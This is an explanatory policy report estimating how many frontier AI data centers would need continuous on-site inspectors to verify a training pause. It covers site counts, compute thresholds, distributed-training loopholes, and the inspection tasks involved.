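# Staffing and paying for round-the-clock inspectors at frontier AI data centers

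## What is round-the-clock inspection of an AI data center?

Round-the-clock inspection of an AI data center means that an outside body keeps people at the site day and night to check that the operator uses its computers only as promised. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have lived for years beside the other side's factories. For AI, it has only been proposed so far. The promise is usually a pause, in which a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level) commits to stop training, or to stop training anything larger than before. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

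### What the building is for

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses racks of specialized chips, the cables between them, and large amounts of power and cooling equipment. Two measures describe its size. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). It indicates only roughly how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. The H100-equivalent measures computing capacity directly. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A hall of 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, counts as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

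The chips do several kinds of work. Training creates a model by processing a vast body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers at each step. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behavior. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer customers.

Large training runs need large sites because they require so much arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, so 16 chips would need about twenty years.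 Under the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would need 28 hours. A real run would take longer, because so many chips lose some efficiency when they work together. Frontier runs have also grown since 2024, and one a hundred times larger would keep the same site busy for about four months.

Training also requires chips to exchange results constantly, over cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second between racks, according to the online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Racks that only produce text could manage with about 100 kilobytes a second, one four-millionth as much. Because training needs such fast connections, developers have preferred to keep a large run in one building. This constraint is loosening, though. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, warn that several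 sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centers as well.

### Why outsiders cannot tell whether a pause is holding

A data center that has stopped training looks much like one that has not from the outside. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in which a company might use 19% of its computing to serve customers and 64% for research that makes models more capable. They want companies to shift much of the research share to customers and safety work. A company would use about as much power and give off about as much heat as before whether it made this shift or only pretended to. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if the operator were trying to hide it.

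Even basic facts about these sites are hard to get. The US government has had to estimate how much power data centers use. In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration proposed collecting the figures every year from each facility of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds inconsistencies between images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and what the companies announced. Satellite images can be used to correct a construction schedule, but they cannot show what the chips are computing.

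A developer can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that no team anywhere is doing something forbidden takes a great deal of evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, offers a partial solution. Computing power is finite, so the more of it an operator can account for, the less remains for anything secret. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) also identifies computing power as something inspectors can measure, and notes that only a few companies have large amounts of it.

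However, the accounting has to be nearly complete. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 73 million chip-hours in a month, and the 28-hour run above uses 2.8 million of them, less than 4%. An inspector who could account for 95% of the chip-hours could still miss it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the way to cheat on almost any limit is to do the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the reports. The Oxford report concludes that a rival's own intelligence-gathering cannot reliably establish compliance with AI rules, so inspectors need to be let in.

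How much inspectors then have to check depends on the promise. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes confirming that a site runs only permitted, finished models from confirming that its training stays within agreed limits. Lui thinks limits on training are harder to check, though they would let some training continue. A cruder promise is to switch the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably take that form, with inspectors and satellites checking compliance, because the technical tools are not ready. Similarly, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the professional literature, describes mechanisms of varying maturity that still need research and testing.

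### Four arrangements that go by the name of inspection

**Occasional visits.** Inspectors arrive, carry out checks and leave. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a data center, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit prompted by a suspicion.

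Periodic inspections can miss a violation that starts and ends between visits. In nuclear verification, the frequency of inspections depends partly on how long a state would need to build a weapon. A 10^25 FLOP training run on 100,000 chips takes about a day, so monthly visits would be of little use against it unless the logs were trustworthy, though they would work much better against a four-month run.

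**Resident inspectors.** A resident inspector works full time at one site but need not be there around the clock. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two people on forty-hour weeks can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours, and fewer when their shifts overlap. Resident inspectors are useful because they get to know the site's records, staff and normal operations, and can arrive unannounced at any hour. An estimate of the staff needed for round-the-clock inspection will be far too low if it assumes that resident inspectors are always present.

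Portal monitoring is a constant check on what enters and leaves a site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors did this outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, without free access to the factory itself. The method suited missiles because they have to leave by the gate, whereas an AI model is a file that can leave by cable or stay where it is. Portal monitoring at a data center would show chips arriving or leaving, which is useful if the promise concerns the size of the site, but it would not show what the chips inside are doing. For that, inspectors would need something like a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips or out of a site for checking. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats taps as the default way to capture evidence.

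Round-the-clock inspection, in the strict sense, means that an inspector is on duty inside the data center at every hour. Wasil and colleagues call this continuous monitoring and describe inspectors who are always present and able to catch an operator tampering with hardware. American meat inspection is similar in that slaughter may not proceed unless government inspectors are on site, so their hours follow the plant's. A data center runs all night, so the same rule would require an inspector there all night.

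Round-the-clock presence is counted in posts. A post is one inspector position that someone must fill at every hour of the year, which takes several people working in rotation.

### Who has proposed what

Wasil and colleagues distinguished periodic inspections, continuous monitoring and challenge inspections in 2024, in one of the earlier papers on the subject. Data center inspection is one of ten methods they review, which also include satellite imagery, whistleblowers and energy monitoring. A person standing in a server hall cannot see a training run, so Wasil and colleagues think the chips would probably need to keep activity logs of some kind for an inspection to detect an unauthorized one. They list doctored logs and concealed hardware among the ways to cheat. They do not say how many inspectors would be needed.

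Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, see the same limitation but are more hopeful. Most of the technical methods they review need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for them. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This would not necessarily require anyone on site overnight, and they do not estimate how many inspectors it would need. They write about treaties between states, where a violator might have the backing of a national intelligence service. They add that many of the same methods would work for a government checking its own companies, which is closer to the case of a developer that has made a public promise.

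MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 goes furthest. Scher and colleagues would have countries declare every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and accept continuous on-site verification there. The draft does not strictly require human inspectors for this. It lists them first among the methods that "may" be used, followed by tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and reruns of declared work. It relies more clearly on inspectors in two cases. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. And where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must power the chips off, while inspectors or some other approved mechanism continually confirm that they stay off.

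The commentary on the draft states more directly than its articles that, with current technology, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better tools exist. The articles on chip use and challenge inspections set no number of inspectors, but they cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country and require access within 24 hours of the call. By the arithmetic above, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the draft's 10^24-operation threshold for prohibited training in under three hours. Scher and colleagues would let officials watch the site from outside during the wait, which would keep chips from being secretly removed but would not stop a training run.

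In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, writing for Uppsala University, propose relying primarily on remote monitoring, with on-site inspection second. The monitoring would use power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site when something looks wrong or a government asks, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities. Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments have historically been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful patron.

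Their evidence is a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The pattern is real but a thin basis for AI, because it came out of a two-day research event and rests largely on bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose cameras and seals guard material that stays in place, whereas a computation leaves nothing to seal. If Scher and Thiergart are right about how little power readings reveal, remote monitoring would miss a modest run at an already busy site, and no anomaly would trigger an inspection. The Uppsala design looks better suited to a time when the monitoring tools have matured, and MIRI's to the years before that. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report about 100 staff at the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague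 and thirty Americans at Votkinsk, but they give no figure for AI inspectors either.

### From sites to a bill

With no published headcount to start from, an estimate has to go link by link:

1. Sites: how many data centers hold enough computing to matter, measured in IT power or H100-equivalents. The answer swings widely with the threshold, since 16 H100-equivalents fit in a corner of a room.
2. Tasks: what an inspector would do there, and which of those jobs need a person at night when a camera or a network tap might serve.
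3. Posts: how many positions per site someone must fill at every hour.
4. People: the posts multiplied by the relief factor, which is the number of full-time employees needed to keep one post filled all year. It is about five, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works fewer than 2,000 of them. Day staff and managers come on top.
5. Cost: the people multiplied by the fully loaded cost of each, meaning pay plus benefits, training, travel, management and other overhead.
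6. Payer: taxpayers, or the developers themselves through fee recovery, in which a regulator charges the firms it oversees.

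## How many data centers would need inspectors?

The number depends mostly on how small a site the pause has to cover. Only two AI data centers are known to have more than 1 GW of IT power, but about 50 are known to have more than 100 MW. MIRI's draft agreement would also cover much smaller sites, down to groups of chips that fit in a single rack. Estimating the number therefore requires working out how large a site must be to exceed the limit on training.

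### From a training limit to a site

Suppose a developer promises to keep every training run at or below 10^26 operations, and inspectors want to cover every data center where a run could exceed that limit within 90 days.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
2. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for each other, so assume they manage 40% of that. Each chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.
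3. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.
4. Each chip also needs a share of the power for its server and the network. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, has a record of a Microsoft site in San Antonio that Globaia, a visualization project, has republished. In 2024 the site had 12,963 H100s and 19 MW of IT power, or nearly 1.5 kilowatts a chip. At that rate 32,000 chips need a little over 45 MW.

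A limit of 10^26 operations points to a site with about 32,000 chips and 45 MW, which would cost about $1.7 billion to build at Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt. The chips and power needed grow in proportion to the limit, so a limit of 10^27 points to 320,000 chips and about 450 MW. A limit of 10^25 points to 3,200 chips, or 400 ordinary eight-chip servers, and 4.5 MW.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the same assumptions, it would have needed 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and the computing used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, a frontier run in late 2026 would need about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, nearly the full capacity of the largest existing data center. So inspectors could police a pause at the current frontier at a handful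 of sites, but a limit of 10^26 operations would cover many more.

The 45 MW figure is softer than it looks, and most of the corrections push it down. A patient cheat who took a year would need only a quarter of the chips. Precision matters too. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier runs now use, and that would cut the requirement to about 16,000 chips. (The 28-hour run in the previous section assumes the faster rate.)

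Newer chips also need less power for the same work. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has a site in Dalton, Georgia, with 12,750 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Epoch estimates that it uses 28 MW and has the computing capacity of 32,239 H100s. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China has almost the same capacity, 31,885 H100-equivalents, but needs 169 MW. Epoch believes it runs on 213,000 H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. A rule covering every site above 100 MW would require inspectors at Zhangbei but not at Dalton.

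A pause should therefore define its sites in H100-equivalents. Outsiders can mostly observe only power, though, so the public counts come in megawatts.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI's list of frontier data centers is the best public source. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the list in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By the end of November 2026 it had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. An entry can be one building or a whole campus. It needs AI hardware and a common chip owner or operator, and as a rule of thumb its buildings lie within 10 km of each other. Unfinished sites count if construction has begun and Epoch thinks they have a significant chance of being completed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the threshold for inclusion as roughly 100 MW when complete, and lower outside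 the United States. The list omits most sites that opened before 2024.

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their size from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling plant limits how many chips can run. Epoch counts and measures the fans on each cooling unit, then estimates the unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It multiplies by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

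Where a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, which is the more reliable method. Otherwise, it estimates the power first and then guesses the number of chips from what the owner was buying at the time, so its H100-equivalent figures are usually less reliable than its megawatt figures.

Given the specifications, the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The errors were smaller where Epoch could check them. Its model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference values, though the researchers had tuned the model on some of the same data. Epoch judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

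Power estimates based on a data center's cooling equipment can be far off. An early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, unrealistic for a building of that size, because its air-cooled condensers were mistaken for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even a correct count of the equipment does not prove that it is running. In a December 2025 satellite image of Zhangbei, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers, which suggested that they were switched off.

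These errors matter more at a threshold of 500 MW than at 100 MW. A June 2026 copy of Epoch's list, on the US data center site *Map & projects*, has 29 sites at 100 MW or more. Only four of them are below 140 MW, where an error of a factor of 1.4 could mean the true figure is under 100 MW. The same list has four sites at 500 MW or more, and errors of that size could make the true number anything from one to seven. The extremes are unlikely because errors in both directions would partly cancel, but a program that inspected only the largest sites would have to measure sites properly before choosing which to inspect.

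### Sites by size

| IT power | Operating, late November 2026 | In the US / elsewhere | Could join by about 2028, from sites Epoch already tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW or more | 2 | 2 / 0 | at least 3 |
| 500 MW or more | 5 | 5 / 0 | at least 5 |
| 100 MW or more | about 50 | about 45 / 5 | perhaps 40 |
| 50 MW or more | about 70 | mostly US | most of the other 30 |

The top two rows come directly from Epoch. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 MW, and the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW. The next three are OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). A sixth site could be just above 500 MW, since Epoch's summary names only the largest five.

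The lower rows are rough calculations. In June, 29 of the 57 sites on the list had at least 100 MW. If about half of the sites on the current list do, there are now about 50. Many of the sites Epoch AI has added since June are small, which would lower that share, but older sites have grown. Meta's site in Los Lunas, New Mexico, went from 87 to 118 MW in one October revision, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The number could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60. The split by country assumes the same proportions as in June, when 27 of the 29 sites were in the United States, one was in Malaysia and one was in China. The figure for 50 MW is little better than a guess between 50 and 99, because the June copy of the list stops at the thirtieth site.

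If the threshold is 32,000 H100-equivalents, however, almost every site on Epoch's list would qualify. Globaia's *The Build-out* ranks 86 of the sites by their eventual size. Only one, an xAI cluster in Atlanta with about 11,500 H100-equivalents, ends up clearly below the threshold. Zhangbei and Dalton end up very close to it, and all the others exceed it once complete. Some of those are still under construction, and data halls without chips don't need inspectors.

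A pause by one company would involve fewer sites, but outsiders would struggle to say which. Epoch AI listed 96 sites in late November and can name the AI developer using the site for only 71 of them, sometimes as a guess. Developers also share sites. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. If Anthropic alone promised to pause, inspectors there would have to separate its work from that of the other two companies, one of which owns the chips.

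Shared data centers may become more common. Colocation companies, which rent out space in their buildings, accounted for 80% of the power in the giant data centers proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

### The half that nobody has listed

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 99 sites on its list held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026. If the rest were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 215 sites worldwide. The 90% confidence interval for the 46% estimate runs from 30% to 79%, which would put the total between about 125 and 330.

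The unlisted sites are probably smaller than the listed ones on average, which would mean there are more of them. If they averaged half the size, the total would be about 330 even at 46% coverage. Epoch acknowledges that data centers below 100 MW are hard to find and could add up to a lot of computing. But it also excludes older sites, so the list could be missing some large ones, such as a campus that opened in 2022 and has since filled up with new chips.

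At most about 550 more sites could meet the 32,000-chip threshold. The 86 listed sites had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September, so at 44% coverage the world had about 32 million, with about 18 million outside the list. Those would fill about 550 sites of exactly 32,000 each. The real number must be well below that, because many chips are in universities, company server rooms and clusters too small to qualify. A world total of 200 to 350 sites seems a reasonable working range.

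The United States has at least about 45 data centers of 100 MW or more, the number Epoch lists. If Epoch missed the same share of these sites as it does of computing in general, the total would be about 100, but it surely misses a smaller share of the large ones.

Longer lists are not limited to frontier AI data centers. The same *Map & projects* site plots 1,544 American data centers from the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, including a Chick-fil-A hiring center in Michigan. Cleanview, which tracks data center construction, counts 574 data centers being built on 278 US campuses but does not identify which are for AI. RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, cites an estimate of about 1,189 hyperscale sites worldwide, 54% of them in the United States. Hyperscale sites are very large data centers run mainly by cloud companies, and many do little AI work.

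The lists also differ on size. Cleanview puts Colossus 2 at 1,836 MW, while Epoch puts it at 1,246 MW. Most of the gap is probably cooling and other overhead, for which Epoch allows 40% by default at a company like SpaceXAI. A 100 MW threshold that didn't specify IT power would cover noticeably more sites than one that did.

### China, Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Outside the United States the counts are poor everywhere, and worst where a treaty would need them most.

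Three of the 86 sites on the September list were Chinese. Globaia warns that this reflects what open sources can verify, not how much China has built. Epoch AI has an older dataset, *GPU clusters*, with more than 500 entries, but it keeps the Chinese records private to protect its sources. The sites that outsiders can identify are modest. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That would be roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the 32,000-chip threshold. The only defensible public count for China is at least three, though intelligence agencies presumably have a better one.

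Europe's capacity is easier to see, but estimates of it conflict. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts it at about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026. One CoreWeave site in Norway accounts for about 51,000 of these, so if RAND's total is right, at most three European sites could have passed the 32,000 line. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, gives Europe about 5% of the world's AI computing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that world capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so Europe's share would be some 750,000, about six times RAND's number. RAND may be counting only identified clusters. At the higher figure, Europe could have up to 23 qualifying sites, though many of its chips are probably in smaller ones.

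Large data centers are planned in the Gulf, but outsiders can confirm little about them. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in 2024 that it would build the region's largest site in Ajman. *Gigawatt site inventory*, an anonymous online list, includes a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 200 MW under construction. For planning purposes, the Gulf might have one or two qualifying sites soon and several later.

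The known sites in Southeast Asia are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where DayOne has two campuses, Nusajaya and Kempas. Nusajaya went from 240 MW on Epoch AI's June list to 473 MW in late November, when Epoch AI briefly ranked it as the fifth-largest site in the world. The June list didn't include the site's owner.

### How growth and grouping change the count

Any count is out of date within weeks. Epoch's total went from 96 sites and 15.1 GW to 99 sites and 15.7 GW in a few days at the end of November. In that time, the number of sites above 500 MW rose from four to five and the number above 1 GW from one to two, because Epoch raised its figures for Prometheus and Colossus 2. Some of the increase is new construction, and some is Epoch learning about earlier construction. A site in Richmond, Virginia, was second on the June list at 658 MW but had dropped out of the top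 five by November. An inspectorate with legal access to the sites would not have this problem, but anyone drawing up its budget in advance would have to rely on these changing estimates.

The combined power of the 86 sites on the September list grew from 5.3 GW in September 2025 to 13.3 GW a year later. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Five American sites should each pass 1.5 GW by the end of 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin should be the largest at 2,263 MW, and the others are New Carlisle, Colossus 2, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. Epoch AI also expects Google's Goodnight campus and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to hold at least two million H100-equivalents each by the end of 2027, which almost certainly means more than 500 MW each.

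Forecasts of this kind tend to overestimate how quickly data centers are built. In September, the 86 sites were projected to reach 17.9 GW by December 1. At the end of November, Epoch's actual total was 15.7 GW, even though it included 13 more sites. The projection of 31.4 GW for January 2028 should be adjusted downward similarly.

Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, counted 181 GW of planned power in giant data centers proposed during 2025, twice the 2024 figure, and attributed almost 60% of planned demand to AI. Its *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts another 84 proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, more than the number of AI sites of that size now known to be operating. Local opposition and shortages of grid power will stop many of these proposals, but if even a quarter are built, an inspectorate sized for today's 50 sites would be too small soon after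 it finished hiring.

The count also depends on whether nearby campuses are treated as one site. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the research firm SemiAnalysis treats Google's campuses around Omaha as one cluster and those around Columbus, Ohio, as another. Epoch lists each campus separately. In June the Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs campuses had 158, 237 and 237 MW, for a total of 632 MW. The two Ohio campuses, at New Albany and Columbus, add up to 642 MW. Grouping the five campuses into two sites would remove three sites from the count at 100 MW and add two at 500 MW.

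Splitting sites into buildings has the opposite effect. When Abilene had two working buildings, Epoch put it at 206 MW, so its present 824 MW implies about eight buildings of roughly 100 MW each. It is one site on the list, but inspectors might have to check eight buildings separately. Staffing depends more on the distance between buildings than on whether the list groups them under one name. One team could cover neighboring buildings on a single campus, but not buildings 10 km apart.

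### Training spread over many small sites

All these counts assume that a forbidden run would take place at one large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that a run could be spread over smaller sites, which is the most serious objection to a high threshold. In their example, a run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centers with 5,000 each. A site of that size needs about 7 MW, well below the 50 to 100 MW at which satellite imagery becomes useful in the Federation of American Scientists' study.

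The technique has the sites exchange results less often than in normal training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes a method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, in which each site independently trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and start again. The inventors found only a small loss from this approach.

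Honest developers also have reasons to spread training across sites. Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centers. *PowerScale* (2026) argues that electricity limits now force developers to do this, because operators often install more hardware than a site can run at full power. A training run then gets only the power that other work leaves over, and no single site can reliably supply enough. RAND sees spreading as a way for Europe to pool clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. So inspectors could not treat traffic between sites as a sign of cheating.

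*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a company linking its own data centers from a run pooled across many small, scattered machines, and leaves open whether methods with little communication can keep up with the frontier. A frontier developer that split a run between its large sites would still be caught, because inspectors would be at all of them. To evade them, it would have to use small undeclared sites or chips rented from someone else. For a pause by a few known companies, one answer is to apply the threshold to the company instead of the building. Any developer above a certain total would have to declare all its chips, including the ones it rents, and accept inspectors wherever it keeps more than a few thousand. That still relies on honest declarations, and it would not help against a government hiding its own program.

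*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses other responses, starting with a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters. The cap makes sense against methods like DiLoCo because each site has to hold a full copy of the model. If that fell short, governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but tracking would become harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could watch for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for hidden training runs.

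Lowering the size threshold greatly increases the number of sites that could need inspectors. The roughly 18 million H100-equivalents outside Epoch's list could fill at most 550 sites at a threshold of 32,000 H100-equivalents, but up to 3,500 at a threshold of 5,000.

Better algorithms would also increase the number of data centers that need inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. A threshold of 32,000 chips would have to drop to about 11,000 after one year and 3,600 after two to guard against the same capabilities. Partly for this reason, their draft would restrict the research behind this trend, which a company's voluntary pause on training probably would not do.

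The draft's own threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is the extreme case, and a single rack of Nvidia's recent chips is enough to meet it. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them are faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work together. The chips outside Epoch's list could in principle make up more than a million such clusters. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

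No inspectorate could staff a million sites. The draft would instead give countries 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, and it could require them to merge those facilities further if there were still too many to monitor. Large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters would use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. At Epoch's average size, all the world's AI chips would fit into about 200 sites, the same number as before. A very low threshold therefore need not require a very large number of inspectors, if governments can make the owners of small clusters move their chips. Without that power, a program that covered only a few hundred large sites would have to accept that a patient developer could train on uninspected clusters.

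## What would the inspectors do, and which tasks need someone there at night?

Inspectors can check a developer's promise to switch a site off by using electricity meters and seals and watching the doors. Nobody can yet reliably check a promise not to train a new model at a site that keeps serving customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data center computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Hiring more inspectors would not solve this, because most of what is missing is equipment and software.

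### Confirming that a site is off

A forbidden training run draws far more power than an empty building. On the previous section's assumptions, exceeding 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 45 MW of H100s, or 28 MW of newer chips like those at Dalton. A closed site might need a megawatt or two for lighting and security. A cheat who hid another 3 MW of newer chips would need more than two years to finish the run.

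Inspectors would put their own meters on every power line into the site, including those from its own generators, and seal the breakers that feed the server halls. A seal is a tag or wire that visibly breaks when someone opens what it secures. An analyst elsewhere could monitor the meter readings from dozens of closed sites at once.

If the power came back on at 2 a.m., someone would have to go and check, but not within minutes. The largest existing site has roughly 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would need about two days to perform 10^26 operations, so an inspector on call nearby would arrive in time. If the limit were 10^25 operations, the site would reach it in only five hours, which is enough time for an inspector to drive there but probably not to fly in.

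Inspectors would also have to make sure the chips stay on site, since a developer could truck them to a building nobody inspects. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a remote location check, in which servers at known places time how quickly a chip answers a message. Only a chip with power and a network connection can answer, so the method doesn't work at a closed site. Inspectors there would need cameras, seals on the racks and a watch on the loading docks. Fortunately, moving chips in bulk is slow. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a distributed run, each site has 5,000 chips, which would fill about 625 eight-chip servers.

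Some campuses would be partly closed. At one like Abilene, which has about eight buildings, a developer could shut half and keep serving customers from the rest. Inspectors would then have the easy job in the closed buildings and the hard job in the ones still running.

### Confirming that a working site is not training

An operator can hide a training run among work for customers because the run needs only a small share of a large site. The previous section's 32,000-chip run would take up about 2% of the largest site, so inspectors there would have to account for 98% of the chip-hours.

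According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed power data from inside a data center does not reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing, even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software trained on power, network and chip-use data recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those operators were cooperative, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. Even at an honest site, if the software checked a million jobs a day and got 5% wrong, it would mislabel 50,000 of them. It could help inspectors choose which jobs to look at, but it could not settle whether the site was complying.

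Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method called compute accounting:

1. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did and when.
2. Inspectors pick entries and rerun parts of the work on computers that both sides trust.
3. They add up the chip-hours they have confirmed and subtract them from the site's total.
4. If too few hours remain for a forbidden run, the site passes.

The second step is the weak one, because Scher and Thiergart call for computers that both sides trust not to leak the operator's secrets, and these do not exist yet. Reruns also have to give the same answer every time, or inspectors cannot tell cheating from random variation. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on network taps, a critic argued that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break the comparison. The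 author replied that inference is mostly repeatable already. The critic accepted this but maintained that training is much harder to repeat. Repeatable inference helps a pause, since inspectors would mostly need to rerun inference.

Another option is to make training physically impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups (of 128, for example) with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could still carry text to customers but not the data that chips exchange in training. At 100 kilobytes a second, the rate mentioned earlier for a rack that only produces text, sending one update for a trillion-parameter model would take about 116 days at one byte per parameter. Even if the update were compressed a hundredfold, each exchange would take more than a day. Methods like DiLoCo, which need few exchanges, might still make a slow training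 run possible, so the limit would not rule out cheating completely.

This approach is attractive because an inspector can look at cables instead of having to examine software. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. Someone would then have to make sure that nobody reinstalled the fast cables.

### The tasks and the people they need

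No published plan says how often each task would have to be done, so the frequencies below are estimates.

| Task | Skills | If the site is off | If it is serving customers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and sample the chips | Chip hardware, data center operations | Full count at the start, then a sample once or twice a year | Sample every quarter, with a daily log of replaced chips | Visiting team, with a resident inspector for the log |
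| Check the building's layout and cabling | Data center operations, networking | At the start and after any building work | At the start, then weekly spot checks | Visiting specialists, then a resident inspector |
| Watch gates and loading docks | Security | All hours | All hours | Person on site, or cameras if the docks close at night |
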